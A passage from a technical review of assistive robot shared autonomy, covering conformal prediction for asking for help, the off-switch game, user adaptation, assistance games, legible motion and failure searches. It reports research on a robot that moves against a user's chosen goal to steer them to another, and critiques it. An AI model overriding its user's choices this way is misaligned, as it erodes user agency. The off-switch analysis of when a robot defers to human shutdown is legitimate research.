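4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose between them.

With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the probabilities are 0.5 for the cup, 0.3 for the canteen and 0.2 for the block, it keeps all three and asks. When they are 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, it keeps only the cup and acts. The robot will keep the right option at least 85% of the time, averaged over possible sets of calibration scenarios. Ren and colleagues raise the cut-off slightly so that this guarantee holds for nearly any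 particular set. An overconfident model gets high scores on the calibration scenarios, which raises the cut-off. The robot then keeps options with lower probabilities and asks more often.

In one test on a real arm, a robot using KnowNo sorted toy food according to preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule with the same planning accuracy asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

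The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly and the new situations to resemble the calibration scenarios. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each one by its worst step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still describes the underlying assumption, exchangeability, as less plausible for sequences. Exchangeability means that the old cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. This can fail because a robot's earlier actions affect what it encounters later, and because a household changes over the months.

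The rule would have a different problem on a joystick-controlled arm, because it counts the plausible options without considering the penalty for a mistake or a question. In the earlier example, the penalty is 10 for a wrong commitment and 1.1 for a question, so a robot that must either commit or ask should commit when its probability for one goal is above 0.89. If the penalty for a wrong commitment is only 2, the threshold falls to 0.45, and the robot should commit even when the two goals are equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures have different penalties. KnowNo would also interrupt when the plausible options begin with the same movement, even though a robot arm could usefully make that movement without knowing the goal.

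Several later systems extend the rule. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds the case where the robot understands the request but cannot carry it out. The robot generates ten candidate movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, compares descriptions of these outcomes with the instruction. If one outcome remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct the movement, and learns from the correction.

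Yuan and colleagues found that the vision-language model was overconfident when the instruction was ambiguous. Conformal prediction can compensate, but only by keeping so many options that the robot asks too often. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it treat too many instructions as ambiguous, and some versions asked for clarification nearly 100% of the time. A better method was to have the model first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rate the outcomes under each one. For example, when the instruction was to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model had to consider that the person might be left-handed, even if all ten candidate movements went to the right.

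When instructions were ambiguous, asking raised the success rate on real hardware by 15 percentage points over a version that never asked, or about three more successes with 20 trials per condition. The robot also needed less physical correction than two earlier methods. In a task with a cup and two bins, the person was in control for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people stepped in whenever they saw fit and 16% when the robot called for help because its movement predictions disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step of human effort, which makes asking seem to take almost no effort.

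Such a rule is clearly useful for surgical robots, since mistakes are dangerous and the surgeon's hands are busy. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025), a system calibrated on 40 instructions classifies new ones as clear, ambiguous or uncertain, and can ask for clarification in the last two cases. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) describes a system that first tries to infer the missing information. Of 60 ambiguous requests, it resolved 35 correctly, failed on 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain.

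Without a rule of this kind, language models may not ask often enough, or at the right moments. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often three OpenAI models asked for clarification when a partner told them to place a piece. With images, GPT-5 asked in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether they did so mainly when instructions were ambiguous.

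### Whose judgement should decide?

When the robot asks, it lets the person's judgement replace its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an extreme version of this choice. The robot does not know $U$, the value to the person of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and let the person switch it off. A rational person who knows $U$ will allow the action only if $U$ is positive, so announcing it is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The best the robot can do alone is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, which is never higher.

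Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and deferring is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when its value is negative. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns whether $U$ is positive from the person's decision, just as it learns which goal is right from the answer to a question.

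As with questions, the argument changes if deferring carries a penalty. At 95% confidence, the person's decision adds only 0.5, so the robot should not interrupt them if the interruption subtracts 1. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result holds only if human feedback carries no penalty, as Freedman and Gleave had already shown.

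Deferring also requires the person to judge well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. The person makes the right decision with probability $r$, and the robot believes the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half. Acting is then worth $10(2p-1)$ on average, and deferring is worth $10(p+r-1)$. Deferring is therefore better exactly when $r$ is greater than $p$, that is, when the person is more likely to be right than the robot.

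This is a simplification, because people may judge large mistakes better than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for that by modelling the person as noisily rational, much like the noisily optimal user who steers the arm. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that this model treats the person as an irrational player, and that the original paper derives the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about the probabilities.

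Even a perfectly rational person can be the wrong one to decide if the robot has information they lack. In Garber and colleagues' main example, an assistant has a program that will delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

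| | Old program | New program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, and this policy has an average value of 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75. Asking about the old program lowers the average because the person cannot tell which program it is and has to give the same answer for both. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less.

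The difficulty disappears if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed to the person, who can then safely decide. If a robot arm asks "the cup or the canteen?", the person can answer because they know better than the robot which one they want. But if it asks whether to grasp the cup by its handle, its camera may have detected a vase behind the handle that the person can't see. Unless the robot mentions the vase, it may be better for the robot to choose the grasp itself.

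## What changes when the person reacts to the help?

Suppose the person wants the cup, which is straight ahead of the hand, and a block is ahead and to the left. The robot wrongly guesses that they want the canteen on the right, so it adds a velocity of 5 cm per second to the right. To stay on course for the cup, the person pushes forward at 10 cm per second and left at 5. The hand goes straight ahead, but the push points 27 degrees to the left, roughly at the block. A controller that infers the goal from pushes becomes more confident that the person wants the block.

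A robot that treats only the person's pushes as evidence of their goal avoids counting its own motion. But it infers the goal correctly only if people push as they would without help, which Javdani and colleagues assume.

### How people change their steering

Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2016), in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, point out that designers usually fit the user model to recordings of direct teleoperation and then apply it to people who are receiving help. This creates a mismatch because help changes how people steer, as the grasping study had already suggested.

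Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this with a computer game. Twenty-four people used the arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into drifting bubbles. In one version the ball followed the keys, and in another it followed the average of the keys and the software's command. In the third it followed only the software, which used the key presses solely as evidence of which bubble the person wanted. Aronson and Short sorted participants' descriptions of their strategies into themes, some of which appear below.

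| Strategy (number of the 24 people) | Keys only | Average of both | Software only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim for clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steer in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Press keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Give little input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The recorded key presses matched these descriptions, with fewer changes of direction as the software took more control. People therefore gave the least informative input in the version that used their input only to infer their goal. This did little harm in the game, because every bubble was worth the same and scores rose as the software helped more, but it would matter more to someone who wanted one particular cup.

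In a second experiment, 30 passers-by used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The "assistance" pulled the arm towards three points in space, none of them above a cup. When the person's and the robot's commands had equal weight, people succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once over the whole session. Aronson and Short conclude that people must have adapted to the interference. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who just pushes towards the cup from wherever the hand is will also correct for some of the pull, and the standard model already allows for this. Success rates rose with experience, but participants had no practice beforehand and may just have been learning the controls.

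Their comments are better evidence. Some looked for positions where the arm would stay still and lowered it from there. One person first moved the joystick around to see how the arm responded, and a goal predictor would have treated those movements as attempts to reach something. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), by the same researchers, proposes treating the assistance as part of the machine the person is learning to operate, and analysing it with control theory.

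### Learning how people respond

Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa propose learning a new user model from recordings made while the robot is helping. Because people under assistance probably still behave much as they do alone, the method starts with the direct-teleoperation model $p_{\text{alone}}$ and changes it as little as the new recordings allow:

$$\min_p \; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{alone}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[f] = \bar f$$

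KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The features $f$ describe how the person reacts, for example whether they have just opposed the robot, and $\bar f$ is their average in the recordings. Suppose the old model gives a 10% chance that the person will press the button to change control mode, but people press it 30% of the time when the robot has just changed the mode for them. The new model raises the probability to 30% in that situation and scales down the probabilities of all other inputs by the same factor.

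A better model changes the help the robot gives, and people may then react differently again. So after each trial, the researchers add the new recording to all the earlier ones, refit the model and recompute the robot's policy.

The 2016 paper only planned an experiment. Javdani (2017) reports the results in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*. Fifty-five people recruited online moved a simulated robot through mazes, with one control mode for horizontal movement and another for vertical. The robot could help only by switching modes. A mode change delayed the person by 0.8 seconds, ten times as long as an ordinary step.

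| | No help | Help with the old user model | Help with the new user model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost per trial | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Rate of conflicting mode changes | – | 0.057 | 0.033 |

A conflicting change happens when the person and the robot both switch at the same moment and undo each other's action. The new model reduced conflicting changes by about 40% but total cost by only 4%, and both differences were significant. Help of either kind had roughly halved the total cost compared with no help. The version with the new model also simulated a few steps ahead, so better planning may explain some of the gain. People still felt more in control with no help than with the new model.

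Cost and conflict also fell over successive trials with the old model. That model stayed fixed, so the people had changed. The new model captures this only partly, because it predicts each input from the last few steps and doesn't model how people learn over many trials.

### A robot that tries to change the person's goal

All the methods so far assume that the person has chosen the right goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) consider cases where the robot has information that another goal is better. For example, someone clearing two bottles off a table steers towards the one on the left, but the robot has information that this bottle is too heavy, or has a less certain estimate of where the bottle is. The robot should head for the bottle on the right if the person is willing to switch. Otherwise it should follow the person's choice,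 because people who lose trust in a robot may stop using it.

The robot doesn't know in advance how willing the person is to switch goals. Nikolaidis and colleagues represent this willingness as a hidden number between 0 and 1, called adaptability and written here as $\rho$. When the person sees the robot heading for a different goal, they adopt that goal with probability $\rho$ and keep their own with probability $1-\rho$. If the robot's movement is ambiguous, a switch is less likely because the person may not notice the disagreement. The model also assumes that people judge the robot's destination from its last few actions only, and in the experiment one action was enough.

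The result is a POMDP with two hidden variables, the person's current goal and their adaptability. Nikolaidis and colleagues call it a mixed-observability MDP because the robot observes the rest of the state. In their version, only the robot moves the arm, and the joystick only supplies information. A robot rewarded only for the task would therefore ignore the person and always go to the better bottle. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for every step on which the person and the robot appear to disagree. They set the reward at 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and the penalty at 0.32 per step.

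Suppose the robot already knows $\rho$ and is $N$ steps from the better bottle. If its direction is unmistakable, the expected number of steps in disagreement is

$$1 + (1-\rho) + \dots + (1-\rho)^{N-1} = \frac{1-(1-\rho)^N}{\rho}$$

Ignoring any discount on later rewards, the robot should insist if 0.32 times this number is less than the extra reward for the better bottle, which is 1.

| Adaptability $\rho$ | Expected penalty, 6 steps to go | Expected penalty, 3 steps to go |
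| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With six steps to go, the robot insists if the person is fairly adaptable and otherwise gives way. With three steps to go, it insists even if the person will never agree. This sometimes occurred in simulation when a stubborn user happened to begin by pushing forward. By the time the robot recognised the stubbornness, it was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

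In practice the robot has to estimate $\rho$, and it can do so by moving against the person's input. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. It moves clearly to the right, and the person clearly keeps pushing left. The robot multiplies each value's probability by $1-\rho$ and rescales, which lowers the average to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The first move to the right therefore gathers information about $\rho$ as well as trying to persuade the person. Hindsight optimisation would assign no value to that information, but this problem has only 520 states, few enough for a POMDP solver to take its value into account.

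In the experiment, 51 people cleared two bottles with a joystick-controlled arm. The researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the better choice for the robot. Each person worked with one of three robots for three trials. One robot always went to the better bottle, one followed the person's choice, and one used the adaptability model.

Of the 16 people whose robot used the adaptability model, 12 went to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final trial. Only 2 of the 17 whose robot followed them changed bottles. Trust in the adaptability robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored people. It was not significantly lower than trust in the robot that followed them, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot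 Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance with comparable trust in experiments on jointly carrying objects and on navigating around people.

In this study, "better performance" means that people ended up at the bottle the researchers had assigned 11 points rather than the one assigned 10. The study is good evidence that a robot can change people's choices by moving against them, but not that they were better off as a result.

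### Is it acceptable to steer people away from their choice?

One objection is that a person who asks for the left bottle should get it. An assistive arm is meant to do what its user wants, and Collier and colleagues found that giving a robot more control already tends to reduce people's sense of agency.

Nikolaidis and colleagues reply that users are not always right. A person may choose an unstable grasp and drop the bottle, or stack something heavy on something fragile. They also point out that their robot, unlike one that always follows its own plan, gives way to people who insist.

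The reply is convincing when the person has chosen a poor way to get what they want, such as an unstable grasp on a bottle they don't want to drop. It is much weaker when the person cares about the choice itself, such as which drink to have. The POMDP cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the designer just assigns one goal a higher reward.

Giving way to people who insist is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the model treats someone who stops resisting as having changed their mind, when they may only be tired. Every push against the robot takes effort for a person with a motor impairment, so the people least able to resist could appear the most adaptable. A designer can make the robot more deferential by raising the penalty for disagreement. In the bottle example, a penalty above 1 per step would prevent the robot from ever openly disagreeing. Telling the person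 that the left bottle is too heavy would often be better still, because they could then judge the reason for themselves. The experiment did not include a robot that explained its actions.

### Assistance games

People can also adapt to help the robot understand them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.

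A hidden-goal MDP is the special case of an assistance game in which $\theta$ is a goal and the person's policy is a fixed part of the environment. In the general game, the person also chooses a policy and can take into account what the robot will learn from their actions. Neither player needs a separate reward for teaching or learning, because both benefit when the robot infers $\theta$ correctly.

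In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot starts out considering every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person values staples slightly more. If they consider only their own turn, they make two staples. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each.

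| Person makes | Value of own items | Robot makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. More generally, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each always leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when $\theta$ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

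The same thing can happen with a joystick. In the earlier example, the hand is at $(0,0)$ and the goals are at $(-1,4)$ and $(1,4)$. If a person who wants the right-hand goal pushes 45 degrees to the right of straight ahead, they make only 86% as much progress towards it as they would by pushing directly at it, but the difference in progress between the two goals is nearly three times as large. A controller with a distance-based cost uses that difference as evidence, so an exaggerated first push could save time overall if it brought the right help sooner.

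Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than solving a POMDP, because the two players have different information and must reason about each other. In general, such games are complete for NEXP, a class thought to be much harder than PSPACE. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this difficulty by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players can see, and so doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.446, two paperclips if it is above 0.554, and otherwise one of each". The person applies the rule, and the coordinator learns something about $\theta$ from their action.

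The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. The difficulty is now the number of actions. With three goals and nine possible pushes, the coordinator must choose at every step among $9^3 = 729$ rules for the person, each of which assigns a push to every goal.

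Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching with simulated people who guided a robot around a grid where some areas were more valuable than others. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teacher visited several good areas. Over 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after watching the teacher.

These teachers knew exactly how the robot would interpret them, but real users do not. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's rules, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, in which the robot estimates during the task how deeply the person reasons about the robot. It uses level-k models from game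 theory, in which a level-0 player does not reason about the other player, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on.

### Showing the person what the robot believes

People can react sensibly to the robot's belief about their goal only if they know what that belief is. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) displayed the probability of each goal on a screen. In a first experiment, ten people steering a robot arm gave significantly less input with the display than without it.

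The researchers then changed the inference to match by adding a penalty for effort to the user model. The penalty equals the size of the push multiplied by the displayed probability of the goal, because someone who can see that the robot has inferred their goal has little reason to push. Suppose the display shows a probability of 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the canteen, and the person makes a push of size 1 that is equally useful for both. Under the standard model, this push would not change the belief. The new model multiplies the cup's probability by $e^{-0.8}$ and the canteen's by $e^{-0.2}$, so the cup falls to 0.69 after rescaling. If the person lets go, the belief stays the same but the robot gradually takes more control. Twelve people tried this system on three kitchen tasks and gave significantly less input than with the standard model, with or without the display.

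A screen takes attention away from the arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, published in June 2026, the robot instead shows its belief by the way it moves. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks like the shortest path to the other. The robot therefore exaggerates, just as the person with the joystick could. It scores the legibility of a movement $a$ in state $s$ by

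$$L(a) = \log \pi_H(a \mid s, g^*) - \log \max_{g \neq g^*} \pi_H(a \mid s, g)$$

where $g^*$ is the goal it considers most likely and $\pi_H$ is the noisily optimal user model. The score is high if a person who wanted $g^*$ would be much more likely to make this movement than a person who wanted anything else. The robot picks the movement that maximises $\lambda L(a)$ minus the remaining distance to $g^*$, so a larger $\lambda$ means more exaggeration.

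The robot blends this movement with the person's command. The person has 60% of the control while the robot's confidence is below 0.6. Their share falls to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and the hand gets closer to the goal. If the person lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people first tried the system on a screen, steering a disc towards one of two distant objects that were close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused for them to say whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred.

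| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When there was no exaggeration, people did barely better than guessing between the two goals. They pushed significantly less with either level of exaggeration. But some people found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the middle one, even though it was slightly less clear.

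Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible movement, their input fell by 27%, and their average rating for intuitiveness rose from 5.1 to 8.3. Trials took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9) because the robot no longer followed the shortest path. The extra time seems worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring.

The experiments used only two goals, deliberately placed where the robot's goal would be hardest to infer from ordinary assistance, so the benefit is probably smaller with most arrangements of objects. The robot used for comparison had also already selected its most likely goal, whereas a robot using hindsight optimisation often moves in a direction that suits several goals. When no goal is clearly the most likely, it has no movement towards a single goal to exaggerate.

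The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible movement should make the mistake easier to notice, but the person might find it harder to correct because a confident robot takes up to 80% of the control near the goal.

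## What happens when the model of the person or the list of goals is wrong?

Most of the methods so far assume that the person's goal is on the robot's list, that it stays the same throughout the task, that the cost function describes how the person steers, and that every object is where the robot has recorded it. If one of these assumptions is false, applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the error. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the robot still acts on them.

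### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the robot's list contains only a cup and a canteen, which it initially considers equally likely. The cup is 10 cm ahead of the hand and 40 cm to the left, and the canteen is 30 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. The person wants a sponge that is not on the list and steers directly to it, 50 cm straight ahead. The table shows how long a detour this path would be for someone who wanted each listed object, and the robot's resulting belief if every 10 cm counts as one unit of cost.

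| Distance moved | Detour for the cup | Detour for the canteen | Belief in the canteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 9 cm | 4 cm | 0.63 |
| 30 cm | 33 cm | 18 cm | 0.83 |
| 50 cm | 65 cm | 44 cm | 0.90 |

For someone who wants the canteen, a 44 cm detour makes this path about 80 times less likely than the best path. But the path is even less likely for someone who wants the cup, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 preserves only how likely the two goals are relative to each other. The robot therefore becomes more confident that the person wants the canteen as the evidence against that goal grows. If the sponge were on the list of goals, the same movement would give the sponge a probability of 0.99.

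A robot that takes over when the probability of one goal reaches 0.8 would turn towards the canteen before the hand had gone 30 cm. Hindsight optimisation has no threshold, but it averages over the same two wrong goals, so when the hand reaches the sponge, the robot would pull it away at 88% of full speed.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect with a simulated arm that had two listed goals. When the arm followed an ideal path to an unlisted third goal, the belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. A controller that set its share of control by that belief would have left the person with no control. Blending by distance also failed, because the path passed close to a listed goal and the robot took control there.

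### When the person changes their mind

A hidden-goal MDP cannot represent a change of goal. Suppose there are two goals, and each push towards one multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7. If the person makes 20 pushes towards the cup and then decides on the canteen, it takes 20 pushes towards the canteen to bring the belief back to even. Until then, the robot helps with the cup, and this delay grows with the number of pushes the person made towards the cup.

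The usual remedy is to allow for the person switching goals, as the ghost-hunting partner CAPIR did. If the model gives the person a 1% chance of switching at each step, the belief in the cup can't exceed 0.99, and about five pushes bring it back to even odds. Fu and colleagues get a similar effect by capping every probability at 0.95, after which three pushes are enough. However, Gopinath and Argall found that a switching model's belief drifts when the person stops pushing.

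### When the person steers differently from the model

If the cost function leaves out something the person cares about, the belief shifts towards whichever goal lies in the direction they move. In an earlier example, the cup stood 60 cm straight ahead, and the block 30 cm ahead and 20 cm to the left. Suppose the person is reaching for the cup but swings left to avoid a hot pan that the cost function ignores. When the hand is 25 cm ahead and 15 cm to the left, the block has a probability of 0.67.

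This mistake usually corrects itself once the person has passed the pan. Misjudging how carefully the person steers does more lasting harm. If the designer scales the costs for someone with a steady hand and the user has a tremor, the system treats every stray push as strong evidence of the user's goal.

### When an object is in the wrong place

In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, the robot had the wrong location for a bite of food and kept pulling the fork back to it. The controller treated the location as certain, so it could not use the person's corrections as evidence that the location was wrong.

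Suppose the recorded position is 3 cm to the left of the real bite, and the robot's pull falls steadily from 10 cm per second at a distance of 6 cm to zero at the recorded position. When the fork is above the real bite, the robot moves it left at 5 cm per second, and the person has to push right at the same speed to keep it still. If they let go to switch to the mode that lowers the fork, it slides left. The robot's belief about which bite the person wants may still be entirely correct. But if there is another bite further to the right, the person's corrections raise the probability the robot assigns to it, and the robot starts to pull the fork too far right.

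A controller could treat the position as uncertain too, by listing several possible positions for each bite. When the person pushed right, it would assign more probability to the positions on the right. This takes little computation, but the controller would need a realistic estimate of the size of the camera's errors.

### Searching for failures automatically

Designers who test these assumptions by hand find only the failures they think of. Fontaine and Nikolaidis automated the search (see the comparison of early and late help for their main findings) with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the worst scenario of each kind. An ordinary optimiser would look only for the single worst scenario, which is probably one where the person pushes the wrong way throughout.

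In one version, the kinds of scenario formed a grid with 25 levels of distance between two bottles and 100 levels of deviation from a straight path. MAP-Elites started with 100 random scenarios, simulated each one, and stored it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picked a stored scenario, slightly changed the bottle positions and the person's path, and simulated the result. If the matching cell was empty, or held a scenario in which the robot had been faster, it stored the new scenario there. After 10,000 simulations, which took about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the cells. An optimiser looking for the worst case filled 39%. Random sampling filled only 48%, because most random pairs of bottles are a medium distance apart.

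The simulated person followed a line of five waypoints to the bottle, each up to 5 cm off to one side. The person pushed harder the farther the hand was from the next waypoint. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this pattern because people in their pilot studies pushed in bursts to correct the robot and then let it take over. A scenario counted as a failure if the hand did not reach the right bottle within 10 seconds.

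When two bottles stood in a line, hindsight optimisation stalled at the nearer one. The researchers traced this to both the cost function and the person's gentle pushes. Javdani and colleagues' cost function assigns a lower cost to each moment once the hand is close to a target. This also weakens the evidence against that target, because the evidence against a goal is the shortfall in the person's progress multiplied by the cost of a moment.

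Suppose the model assigns each moment a cost of 1 if the goal is the far bottle, but only 0.25 if it is the near one, because the hand is already close to it. The bottles are in line, so the person pushes towards both, but at half the speed the model expects. Each push counts 0.5 against the far bottle and 0.125 against the near one. After ten such pushes, the near bottle has a probability of 0.98, and the robot's pull towards it cancels the person's gentle push.

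When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the reduction in cost near targets, the robot reached the right bottle. They suggest keeping the reduction but starting it closer to the target when objects are close together. They also suggest penalising actions that lead to very high confidence in one goal, and allowing for the possibility that the person changes goals. Using a joystick and a real robot arm, they reproduced failures that the search had found in simulation, so the simulator alone did not cause them.

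The test of policy blending used a single goal and an obstacle, so it did not involve goal inference. The robot had 60% of the control. In 20,000 simulations per method, blending caused the collisions Trautman had predicted across much of the grid, even where the person steered almost perfectly. In the stored worst-case scenarios without a collision, hindsight optimisation took 6.70 seconds on average, compared with 7.95 for blending, but the hand sometimes moved back and forth without making progress when the goal was directly behind the obstacle.

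*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) made the search more efficient with a neural network that predicts how a simulation will turn out. The program uses these predictions to search for failures, runs real simulations of only the most promising scenarios, and retrains the network on the results. Each method's score is the sum of the longest times found in each cell, so with 2,500 cells and a 10-second limit, the maximum is 25,000. After 10,000 simulations, the best version of the new method scored 21,400, compared with 11,758 for MAP-Elites and 9,647 for random sampling.

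The new search found failures when the bottles were far apart and the person steered almost perfectly. MAP-Elites had found none under these conditions, which made them look safe. A search of this kind can prove that a failure exists, but finding none may only mean that the search was not thorough enough.

Bhatt and colleagues also searched for failures in the task where a person and a robot work on the same boxes. In one failure, the person had finished box A and the robot had finished box C. The robot was closer to B than to A, so it would go to B unless the person was likely to go there. Suppose the robot's belief about the person's next box was 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. B then had a 60% chance of being free, so the robot set off for it. The person was also going to B, and the robot had to go back to A. The mistake came partly from keeping A on the list of the person's possible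 goals after the person had finished it. With A removed, the probability that the person was going to B would have been 0.57, and the robot would have gone straight to A.

The researchers recreated four of the failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. They describe such cases as rare, and estimate that a study would need a very large number of participants to observe them if people behaved freely. Some failures were not caused by inference. In one, the robot inferred the goal correctly but had to replan because its arm was about to hit itself.

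### Detecting that no goal fits

The simplest remedy for a missing goal is to add a hypothesis that the person wants something else. This hypothesis must also predict how the person will push, and the natural choice is to treat every push as equally likely. With nine possible pushes, each has a probability of about 0.11. If the person keeps making a push that has a probability of only 0.02 for someone who wants the cup and 0.05 for someone who wants the canteen, the "something else" hypothesis becomes more probable relative to both.

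| Number of pushes | Canteen, without "none of these" | Canteen, with it | "None of these" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The robot can then return control to the person or ask what they want. KnowNo, the rule for robots that take instructions, has such an option.

Zurek and colleagues estimate how rational the person would have to be if they wanted each goal. The noisily optimal user model normally has a fixed scale, but here the scale is a number $\beta_g$ that the robot estimates separately for each goal. A high value means that the person steers carefully towards $g$, and zero means that they push at random. Using Dragan and Srinivasa's approximation for the probability of a path, the estimate is

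$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + \text{detour}_g)}$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps so far, $k$ is the number of dimensions the person controls, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite when there is no detour. Dividing the detour by the time matters because even a careful person makes more small errors on a longer path. The robot's share of control is $1 - 1/\hat\beta_g$ for the most likely goal, or zero if $\hat\beta_g$ is below 1.

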